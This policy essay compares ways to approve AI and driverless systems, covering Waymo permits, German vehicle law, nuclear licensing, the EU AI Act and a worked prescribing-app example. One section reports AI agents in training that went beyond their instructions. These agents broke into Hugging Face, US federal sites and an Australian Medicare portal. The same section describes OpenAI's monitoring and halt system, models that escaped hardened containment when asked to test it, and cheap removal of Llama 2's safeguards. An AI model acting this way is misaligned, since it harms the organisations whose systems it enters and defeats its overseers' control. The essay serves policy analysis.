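The D.C. bill could also favour Waymo, which supports it. Applicants would have to drive 250,000 test miles in the District, according to Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles*. That is five times what California requires of light vehicles at each testing stage. Waymo says it has already driven more than 300,000 miles there, while a newcomer would start from zero. The fees for a three-year permit come to $6 million, or $10,000 per car per year for a fleet at the initial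 limit of 200. Waymo, a sister company of Google, can afford that more easily than a start-up.

The council may not have intended to favour anyone. Waymo's support does not show that it asked for these terms, and industry witnesses at the July hearing objected to the mileage tax, the fleet limit and a ban on paid rides until 2028. The bill's lead sponsor said the District did not need to be the first city with driverless cars, but he did not want it to be the last. Competition between cities may therefore have helped put the bill on the agenda without making its terms lenient.

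Both companies are also lobbying the federal government, which could override any advantage they win locally. Waymo spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying from April to June 2026, more than twice what it spent a year earlier and close to Uber's total, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026). Uber plans to propose mixed fleets in other states as those states write their laws.

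## Dangers that arise outside any approved setting

In many places a company needs a permit to run robotaxis, but some of the most serious dangers from the most capable AI models arise where nobody has to ask for permission. In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, got into other organisations' computers while their developers were still training and testing them. No state, city or sector regulator had examined these agents, because nobody had yet applied to use them.

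### Break-ins during training and testing

Developers train their most capable models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that succeeds. Many of these tasks involve writing and running code, so a model may act on real computers before its training ends. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that a model at this stage may not have finished its safety training.

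In July 2026 OpenAI's AI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI then stopped the research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

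Staff use carries similar risks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI discovered this after letting some employees use the model, and it suspended their access while it wrote new tests. Outside testing can go wrong too. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company misconfigured its setup and let the model onto the internet.

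OpenAI stopped again in late September, halting training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites that summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Some agents took information that the Securities and Exchange Commission had already made public and posted it elsewhere. Others found developer keys to Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. The harms were mild, but the company thought them serious enough to warn the agencies.

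On 7 August OpenAI judged that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and by 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, it was sure. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A regulator who waits for a company to propose a use would not have heard of such a model until it had been inside the company for weeks.

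Approval by setting can cover some testing. California requires a permit to test a driverless car because the car is tested on public roads, where other people can get hurt. A language model is trained in a data centre, and the public is exposed only if containment fails.

### OpenAI's own approval stages

OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages (research, use by its own staff, and release to customers) and requires a review before a model moves from one to the next. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, research models run in sealed environments, staff use requires alignment tests (checks that a model behaves as its developers intend) and close monitoring, and release adds protection against misuse. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI has resumed training its most advanced models, now without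 internet access.

The monitoring begins with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself goes down.

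The time before the decision matters more than the 35 seconds. Under these targets, about an hour could pass between the first flag and the halt, and an agent can do a lot in that time. Before the summer, OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every training run that used tools, and one break-in went unnoticed for two months.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company describes full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal it has not reached, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. California's DMV also asks robotaxi companies for a safety case, but an official reads it and can refuse the permit.

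These stages have most of the parts of an approval regime, including a defined unit, evidence and a rule about which changes need a new decision. But the applicant and the judge work for the same company. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has an internal safety group make recommendations, which the company's leaders accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. Leaders may be right to reject a recommendation, but they also bear the losses from accepting it. OpenAI halted its own training twice in three months, so its judgement deserves some trust, but nothing obliges other companies to do the same. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it gives officials no decision to make.

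### Models with no fixed use and no deployer

Approval for a stated use requires someone to state the use. The maker of a general chatbot does not state one, but it runs the model on its own servers, so it can refuse requests, close accounts and keep records for investigators. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up these abilities.

Some approvals still apply after a model is published. A company that builds an open model into a device for reading scans still needs the FDA's clearance, and one that builds it into a robotaxi still needs California's permits. But these approvals do not cover people who would never apply for them. Somebody who downloads a model to write malicious software has no product or premises to approve and no licence to lose. Criminals have always ignored permits, but AI models reduce the skill they need to do harm.

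The developer's safeguards do little to fill this gap. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that users can cheaply remove them, particularly from open-weight models. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues retrained the largest version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 on one graphics processor. It then refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests on two standard tests and kept its general abilities. Users also find prompts that get around the safeguards of closed models, and thieves may steal the weights, but the developer of a closed model can fix a weakness for everybody at once.

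### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the portal where Australia publishes statistics on Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. The agent had no account or password, but it got the server to carry out commands that it entered through the interface for public reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. The agent reached four government systems in all.

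OpenAI discovered this in mid-August while reviewing old training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face attack. It told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia, which runs the portal, read the email the next day, informed the country's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The emails and texts behind Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays by both the company and the Australian government.

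Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late notice (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He called the direct effects minor. Australia said it would investigate whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Even the strictest rules on AI uses in Australia would not have prevented this, because nobody had proposed to use the agent there. Australia could only react. In the earlier example of ten cities, a national government could set a minimum rule to protect the neighbours of lenient cities, but no government can set one for both Australia and the United States. That September, President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to share information on AI dangers, which falls far short of a common rule.

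Faster notice is a more modest aim. If New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents had applied and covered this breach, officials there would have received a report in August, but they would have had no duty to notify the Australian government.

### One fault behind many permits

Regulators who approve one system at a time may all approve products that use the same model or software. Waymo cars' failure to stop for school buses in Austin was also a danger in every other city where they ran. Products built on the same general-purpose model may have nothing else in common, such as a clinic's note-taker and a bank's payment assistant, and no regulator looks at both.

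Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments on the same day. Each had reasonably chosen a well-regarded product.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use software with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing for a day in any year. If the failures are independent, about one hospital loses its software each year, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all the failures come from one shared fault, no hospital is affected in most years, but in a rare year all 1,000 lose their software on the same day. Both cases average one failure a year. A committee that examines its own hospital's risk will find the same 1 in 1,000 chance in either case, so it has no reason to refuse the software.

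Shared models can also concentrate harm on particular people. Suppose ten employers use hiring tools that each wrongly reject 20 percent of qualified applicants. If the tools make independent mistakes, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is about one in 10 million. If all ten employers use the same tool, and it judges her the same way every time, the chance is 20 percent. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called this pattern "outcome homogenization" in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). An audit of any one employer, like those New York City requires, would give the same result in both cases.

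Risks can add up even when no individual system malfunctions, as they did when Waymo's waiting cars blocked streets during San Francisco's power failure. Regulators there could have limited the number of cars, but nobody counts how many general-purpose AI systems are in use.

### What a state or city cannot test

The developers' own tests rely on things that no local regulator has. The detectors in OpenAI's monitoring read the model's internal activity, which only somebody running the model can see, and the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. When OpenAI rebuilt its containment, it had its strongest models attack the new system, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. An inspector without a comparable model would probably have approved the system.

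National bodies are better placed than states or localities to assess these dangers. OpenAI lets the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute test its products under voluntary agreements. This work has included joint test attacks on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI credits these governments with expertise in machine learning, national security and measurement. Colorado budgeted only 40% of one employee's time for its whole AI law. Some of the relevant knowledge is also classified, including the federal benchmark for AI hacking ability.

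A large state could hire specialists, and California might do it well. But if every state tested dangerous models, each test would need access to a version without safeguards and would add a chance that the model escapes or somebody steals it. Meta's accident happened at a company that specialized in testing. More sites produce better evidence about ordinary uses such as sepsis alerts, but for a model that can break into well-protected systems, a few very secure testers are safer than fifty.

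Skill and access are not sufficient either. OpenAI had both and still learned of some failures only when its staff used the model.

### Defences that work whichever model is used

Not everyone concludes from these gaps that governments should control the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when the models spread. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harmful uses, "the most neglected component today" of the response to AI.

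This argument has a lot in its favour. A defence at the target works against open and closed models, foreigners and residents, and people who use no AI. It also avoids giving officials a power over publication that they might abuse. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* sets out the drawbacks of restricting what companies may release, proposes ways to build resilience without such restrictions, and examines why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience measures. One likely reason is that voters do not notice attacks that a well-maintained system prevented.

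*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sorts such measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. All three would have helped in Australia. The government could have kept non-public files off a server that answered public requests, fixed the flaw that let strangers run instructions on it, and monitored it closely enough to detect an intruder before September. These steps were worth taking even without the risk from AI, because a human hacker could have used the same flaw.

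Controls can also apply at the step where a plan becomes dangerous. A person with a model's instructions for making a pathogen usually needs custom DNA, and the companies that make it can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. This is regulation by setting, applied to the DNA supplier instead of the AI. But in 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite dangerous sequences so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 percent of the variants most likely to work. The remaining 3 percent are a concern, as are suppliers in countries that do not require screening.

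Another difficulty is that people put off repairing software. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England through a flaw that Microsoft had released a fix for two months earlier. States and cities run hospitals, water systems and schools, so they could do a great deal to get repairs installed without any power over AI companies. But no one can install a fix for an unreported flaw, and Astra was rated "Critical" for its ability to find unknown flaws.

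In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work, partly because it is hard to anticipate every condition of use. This slow spread gives regulators of hospitals and banks time to learn, but it offers less protection against attackers, who have no safety rules to satisfy, or against agents in training, which reached live government systems before anyone had decided to deploy them.

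The resilience argument is strongest where defenders can act in advance and survive a mistake, as with most computer crime. It is weaker for a new pandemic, which a single successful attack could start and which may take months to remedy.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

The urgency of the biological danger depends on how much AI helps people who lack training. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to perform tasks in a real laboratory with either AI models or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Among those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the others, a difference of one person.

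This trial is better evidence than quizzes about biology because the participants had to do the work with their hands. It suggests that practical skill was still a barrier in mid-2025, but it does not rule out a useful gain from AI. So few people finished that if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more than two times in three. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

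The trial provides little evidence about later models, which are much more capable, or about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and may lack only advice. A regulator could not safely use it to exempt a model released in late 2026. But it shows that researchers can measure the danger with a laboratory and a few months of work, and officials could repeat the trial with each generation of models.

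### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of the model's hacking ability. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. This was approval by user and purpose, but by a company instead of a regulator. Anthropic chose who could use the model, limited the work to defence, and could withdraw access because the model ran under its control.

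The programme avoided several weaknesses of local approval. Anthropic had the model and knew what it could do, and its decision applied in every country at once. But outsiders had no say in the choice of partners, and a rejected applicant had nobody to appeal to. A developer is also less likely to notice a town's water utility than a large software company, although the utility may be easier to attack.

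Outsiders could not easily check whether the danger justified the restriction. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. These findings support a delay more than a permanent ban.

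The delay lasted two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic was now restricting requests instead of users. This can control a product with no fixed use, because nobody has to list the uses beforehand. But it depends on guessing people's intentions from what they type, and a request to test a network for flaws may read the same whether it comes from the network's owner or from a thief. The safeguards will therefore turn away some defenders if they are strict and help some attackers if they are loose.

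Federal export controls cut off the model three days later and stayed in place until 1 July, so the first release was too short to test the safeguards. OpenAI similarly added stronger safeguards for Astra's release. Both companies could do this only because they kept the weights.

### What better local rules could fix

| Danger | What a state or city could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Harm during training or staff use | Require prompt incident reports from developers within its borders | Training that moves elsewhere |
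| Models with no fixed use | Control which models hospitals, schools and its own agencies use | People who never apply |
| Harm from other jurisdictions | Repair its own systems and watch for intruders | Unknown flaws, and slow notice from abroad |
| One fault in many systems | Record the model behind each approved product and require a fallback | Faults that nobody detects before they spread |
| Lack of access and skill | Share testers and rely on national findings | Tests that need the weights or classified knowledge |

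Shared faults are the easiest gap to narrow. Colorado will require companies to tell rejected applicants how to find out the name, version and developer of the software involved. If every application for approval gave the same details about the underlying model, regulators could pool them to see how many hospitals depended on one model and warn all of them when it failed. Regulators could also require each hospital to show that it can work for a day without the software. Neither measure requires them to understand how the model works.

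Harm during training is difficult to prevent through local approval. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California could in theory require a permit for the laboratory, much as the federal government licenses a reactor at one site. But companies can easily move training, so California would face the same pressure to weaken its rule as the two states competing for a laboratory. If it kept the rule and the training moved to Texas, Californians would be no safer from an escaped agent.

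No local rule can recall published weights or bind a laboratory in another country. A state can and should make its water system harder to attack, whatever Congress does about models, but it cannot find out what an unreleased model can do unless the developer or a national government tells it.

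## Combining approval of the model with approval of the setting

A state could get the information it lacks from a national authority that had already examined the model, and then decide only where and how people may use it. Germany divides the approval of driverless vehicles in roughly this way, and the United States has had a similar option for nuclear reactors since 1989.

### Germany's three steps for a driverless vehicle

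German law has allowed driverless vehicles on public roads since 2021, provided they stay within an approved area and a qualified person can switch off the driving system remotely. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists three steps: a federal permit for the vehicle, approval of the operating area, and registration. The detailed rules are in the ministry's 2022 ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*.

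The manufacturer first applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) with an operating manual, a safety concept, an IT security concept, a description of what the vehicle can do and a catalogue of test scenarios. It must also show that the vehicle copes with conditions that tests cannot reproduce. The KBA reviews these documents and brings in the federal cybersecurity office for the IT part. It then inspects a vehicle, which the manufacturer lends free of charge, to check whether the documented security measures are in place. The KBA can later demand access to the software and algorithms.

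Next, the operator draws its area on a digital map and applies to an authority chosen by the state, or to the federal motorway company for motorways. That authority considers:

- whether, according to the federal permit, the vehicle can drive itself in this area
- whether the roads meet the permit's technical requirements
- whether the service would endanger people much more than ordinary local traffic does
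- whether other public interests, such as pollution control, stand in the way

It also checks the operator's staff, since the remote supervisor needs a technical qualification and training from the manufacturer. The German authority must consult the affected local government but does not need its consent. The approval can start with a temporary ban on carrying passengers.

Finally, the registration office confirms that the vehicle has a federal permit, an approved area and insurance, and records in the vehicle's papers that it is restricted to that area.

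Germany is stricter than California about changes to vehicles. A manufacturer needs the KBA's approval before anyone uses a modified vehicle, and the ordinance makes no exception for software. In California, a robotaxi company can replace much of its driving software without applying for anything. The German rule prevents this, but it could also slow urgent fixes unless the KBA approves them quickly.

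### Reactor designs and reactor sites

Until 1989 an American power company needed one permit to build a reactor and a second to run it, so a local dispute could stop a plant after the company had paid for it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial operation, largely because the county and the state refused to take part in evacuation planning.

In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added a licensing route that settles most questions before construction. A design certification covers a standard reactor, within stated limits on conditions such as earthquakes and flooding. An early site permit covers a site's geology, its population and the obstacles to an evacuation, among other things. A combined licence then lets a company build and run a plant. If the company uses a certified design on a permitted site, the NRC examines only the remaining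 questions, such as whether the site falls within the design's limits. Opponents can't normally reopen questions about the design at each new site.

If a design review takes *D* months of work and a site review takes *S*, licensing *n* plants separately takes *n*(*D* + *S*) months. Reviewing the design once takes *D* + *nS*, which saves (*n* − 1)*D*, or nothing for a single plant. For ten plants, with 40 months for the design and 20 for each site, the total falls from 600 months to 240. If design changes meant the NRC had to review half the design again for each later plant, the total would be 420.

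The American record has been closer to the last two cases than to the first. The NRC certified Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor in January 2006, but Westinghouse applied to amend the design the next year, and the amended version took effect only at the end of December 2011. The Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a combined licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. For most of that time the NRC was reviewing the design and the plant at the same time, which the new route was supposed to avoid. Some other applicants with the same design waited longer. The Lee project in South Carolina, which had applied a few months before Vogtle, took nine years, partly because a court ruling on nuclear waste held up licences for about two years and partly because the company was in less of a hurry.

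These figures show no saving, but they are a poor test of the idea because only two American projects had begun building AP1000s by the time Vogtle opened. Vogtle's reactors started commercial service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Faster licensing could not have prevented most of the delay, which came during construction. But the new route made it much harder for a dispute like Shoreham's to stop a finished plant.

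### Whether two steps mean double the delay

*Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, objects that local authorities can order new tests of abilities the KBA has already approved. Bitkom also says it is unclear whether adding a few adjoining streets requires a full new examination. When a fleet's area changes, the operator has to amend every car's papers. Bitkom wants the local check limited to roads and infrastructure, and eventually wants the KBA to take over that check as well.

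Bitkom speaks for companies that want faster approval, but it has a point about duplication. The KBA must already find that the vehicle does not endanger people, and the state then asks a similar question about the area. The questions differ, because a vehicle that is safe in general may still be unsuitable for a narrow street outside a school. A state office could answer the local question without testing the car's brakes again. A federal guide from 2024 describes how states should assess an area, but it is only a recommendation.

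The second step cannot yet have delayed a regular service, though. An operator has to attach the federal permit to its application for an area, and the KBA said on 27 April 2026 that no vehicle in Germany held one, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report from the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The KBA had approved about 250 test vehicles, but no company had turned a pilot into a regular service.

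Companies may have held back from applying because they expected different procedures in each state, and the research service cites a study that found such fears. But it concludes from studies and industry statements that the main obstacle seems to be the lack of international rules and technical standards, because a company cannot sell enough vehicles in Germany alone. European approval for driverless vehicles exists but covers only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year.

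The German system will get a better test soon, as Volkswagen plans to start series production of its driverless ID. Buzz in 2027 (Walsroder Zeitung, *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen*, 2026). In June 2026, Germany's technical inspection association tried out a road test for approving operating areas in Berlin, using a research car from the Technical University of Munich (AUTO BILD, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026).

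Two authorities could save time by working in parallel, as California's two agencies could have done for Waymo. But a change to the design can force the second authority to redo its work, as Vogtle showed. Parallel work makes most sense when the product is nearly finished.

### The EU's separate rules for models and uses

The EU's AI Act regulates both models and their uses, under different supervisors. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, and give companies that build on them the information those companies need to comply, according to *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), a legal analysis. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold, its developer must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers, but they do not need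 its permission to release a model.

The second set of rules depends on a system's intended purpose. Systems for uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement count as high-risk, as do some AI systems inside regulated products such as medical devices. The provider must manage the risks, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. For most stand-alone uses, the provider carries out that assessment itself, without outside approval. An independent body assesses many of the medical devices. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. National authorities supervise compliance with these rules.

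The rules on high-risk uses do not apply yet. For stand-alone systems, the EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI inside regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The postponement became law through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, explains that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to write the technical standards that companies will use to show compliance. In the meantime, the EU has rules for the general-purpose model behind a hiring tool, but most of the Act's duties on the tool itself do not apply yet.

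### Who becomes responsible when a use changes

Under the AI Act, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system without building anything. For example, an employer that starts using a general chatbot to rank job applicants has changed the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one, so it takes on the provider's duties. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes this as reclassifying companies further down the chain.

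The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer is therefore responsible for the use it chose, but a sentence in the chatbot's terms can leave it without the documents it needs. Colorado's new law excuses chatbot developers in a similar way.

It is harder to say when a company that retrains a model becomes responsible for the model itself. Teichmann calls this one of the Act's most significant grey areas. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a new model if its retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A threshold like this spares small firms from documenting somebody else's model. But it measures computing power rather than danger, so the researchers who removed the safeguards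 from Llama 2-Chat for under $200 would have fallen far below it.

### What the two levels have to tell each other

A hospital or a state office can rely on an earlier approval only if it knows what that approval covered. Under some existing rules, this information already passes from one party to another.

| Information | Who needs it | An existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Whoever builds on the product or operates it | German manufacturers give operators the safety and IT security concepts |
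| Known limits | Companies that build on a model | The EU makes model developers document them |
| Permitted uses | Operators and inspectors | German vehicle papers record the approved area |
| Incident reports | The authority that can stop the use | Nolla must tell Utah about a severe adverse event within 24 hours |
| Notice of updates | Everyone who approved the earlier version | Colorado will make developers notify customers of changes likely to alter results materially |

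The body that approves the model and the body that approves the setting have to report to each other. In Germany, the KBA must tell the state authority when it withdraws a vehicle's permit, and the state must then withdraw its approval of the area. The state tells the KBA about every area it approves, so the KBA knows where each type of vehicle is running. But the ordinance does not require the KBA to announce modifications it has approved, so the state has to rely on the operator, which must report changes that affect its own application.

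A missing notice matters because an update can improve a product on average and make it worse in a particular place. Suppose an update to a prescribing system cuts the error rate from 2 to 1 percent for most patients, but raises it from 4 to 9 percent for people with kidney disease, who often need different doses. If 5 percent of patients nationally have kidney disease, the overall error rate falls from 2.1 to 1.4 percent, and a national regulator would reasonably welcome the update. At a clinic where 30 percent have it, the rate rises from 2.6 to 3.4 percent. The update raises the overall error rate wherever more than one patient in six has kidney disease.

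The clinic's approval was based on tests of the old version, so it is no longer good evidence about the product in use. An approval should therefore specify the version it covers, and the developer should keep that version running until clinics have repeated a short test on the new one. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long, so the clinic could install them at once and have a doctor check every prescription until the test is complete. Utah requires the same check of Nolla's prescriptions after a severe adverse event.

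### Five hazards of one prescribing system

Suppose one developer offers both a general-purpose model and a prescribing app built on it, and a clinic wants to use the app. Teichmann proposes giving each duty to whoever has control, can foresee the harm, benefits from the product and is capable of acting. The table applies that idea to five hazards and describes what each party should do, which goes beyond what American law now requires.

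| Hazard | Developer | National regulator | State | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a pathogen | Tests the model before release and protects the weights | Repeats the main tests and can stop the release | No useful role | No useful role |
| False medical advice | Tests the app on every drug and condition it covers | Decides which uses the evidence supports | Decides when a doctor must sign | Reports errors |
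| Mismatch with local patients | Publishes results for each group of patients | Requires those results | Pools data from small clinics | Runs a silent trial |
| Staff over-reliance | Shows the reasons for each recommendation | Requires tests with typical staff | Limits how many prescriptions one doctor may supervise | Checks how many errors its staff catch |
| Faulty update | Gives notice and keeps the old version available | Defines which changes need approval | Can suspend the app's permission | Repeats its test and reports problems |

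The first row is the simplest, because only the developer and a national body have the access and skill it requires. The developer should also lead on false advice and faulty updates, since it can fix both for every clinic at once. The clinic should lead on local mismatch because it has the patients' records.

Over-reliance is the hardest to allocate. The developer can foresee it and influences it through screen design, but only the clinic controls how much time its staff have to check each prescription. The clinic can measure over-reliance by inserting wrong recommendations into the queue, counting how many the staff catch, and removing the rest before they reach a patient. Airports test their X-ray screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to the scans of real bags.

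If a separate company builds the app, it takes over the developer's duties for medical advice. It then depends on the model's developer to tell it about updates, and a clinic may be two contracts away from the people who made them.

### A hazard left with no one

A completed table can still miss a hazard caused by the interaction between two rows. Suppose the app makes 10,000 recommendations, 200 of them wrong, and staff catch 80 percent of the errors, so 40 reach patients. An update cuts the wrong recommendations to 150 but makes the app's explanations more fluent and confident. Staff then check less carefully and catch only half the errors, so 75 reach patients.

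The developer's tests show an improvement, so the update meets the regulator's conditions. A doctor still signs every prescription, as the state requires. If the clinic repeats only its silent trial, it also finds better accuracy, but it misses the harm because nobody acts on the results in a silent trial. Harm to patients has nearly doubled, though each party can show that it did its job. The clinic would find the problem only by repeating its check on the staff after the update, and nobody has told it that a more accurate version might require that.

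A use can also fall outside every approval. If the regulator, the state and the clinic all considered the app only for acne, none of them has tested what it tells a patient who asks about chest pain. The developer's terms may forbid such questions, but that doesn't protect a patient who asks anyway.

An authority can also assume that another has checked the system. Utah says that its agreement with Doctronic is not an approval, and the FDA has signalled that it will not intervene. Neither has found the chatbot safe, but a patient might reasonably believe that one of them had. The problem also arose in Germany, where a comment on the 2021 draft law, among the Bundestag's papers, objected that the draft did not make clear which authority would approve operating areas.

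Critics of divided approval are right that it creates these gaps. A single regulator would have fewer boundaries, but it could still leave some products unreviewed, as the FDA does with chatbots whose makers claim no medical purpose. It would also need to know how to test whether a model gives dangerous help with pathogens and how each clinic is staffed. A more practical remedy is to assign responsibility in advance for every hazard the separate approvals miss. Whoever gives the last permission before patients use the product could be required to list what the earlier approvals covered and, if anything is missing, either test for it or refuse the use. The state would have to do this work for small clinics, because they have the fewest staff.

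Liability law can protect victims even when the authorities have missed something. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is liable for harm it causes even if no one proves fault, and a technical failure is normally no excuse. An injured person can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, so she doesn't have to find out whether the KBA, the state or the manufacturer missed something. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that insurers and manufacturers have yet to settle how to divide the cost.
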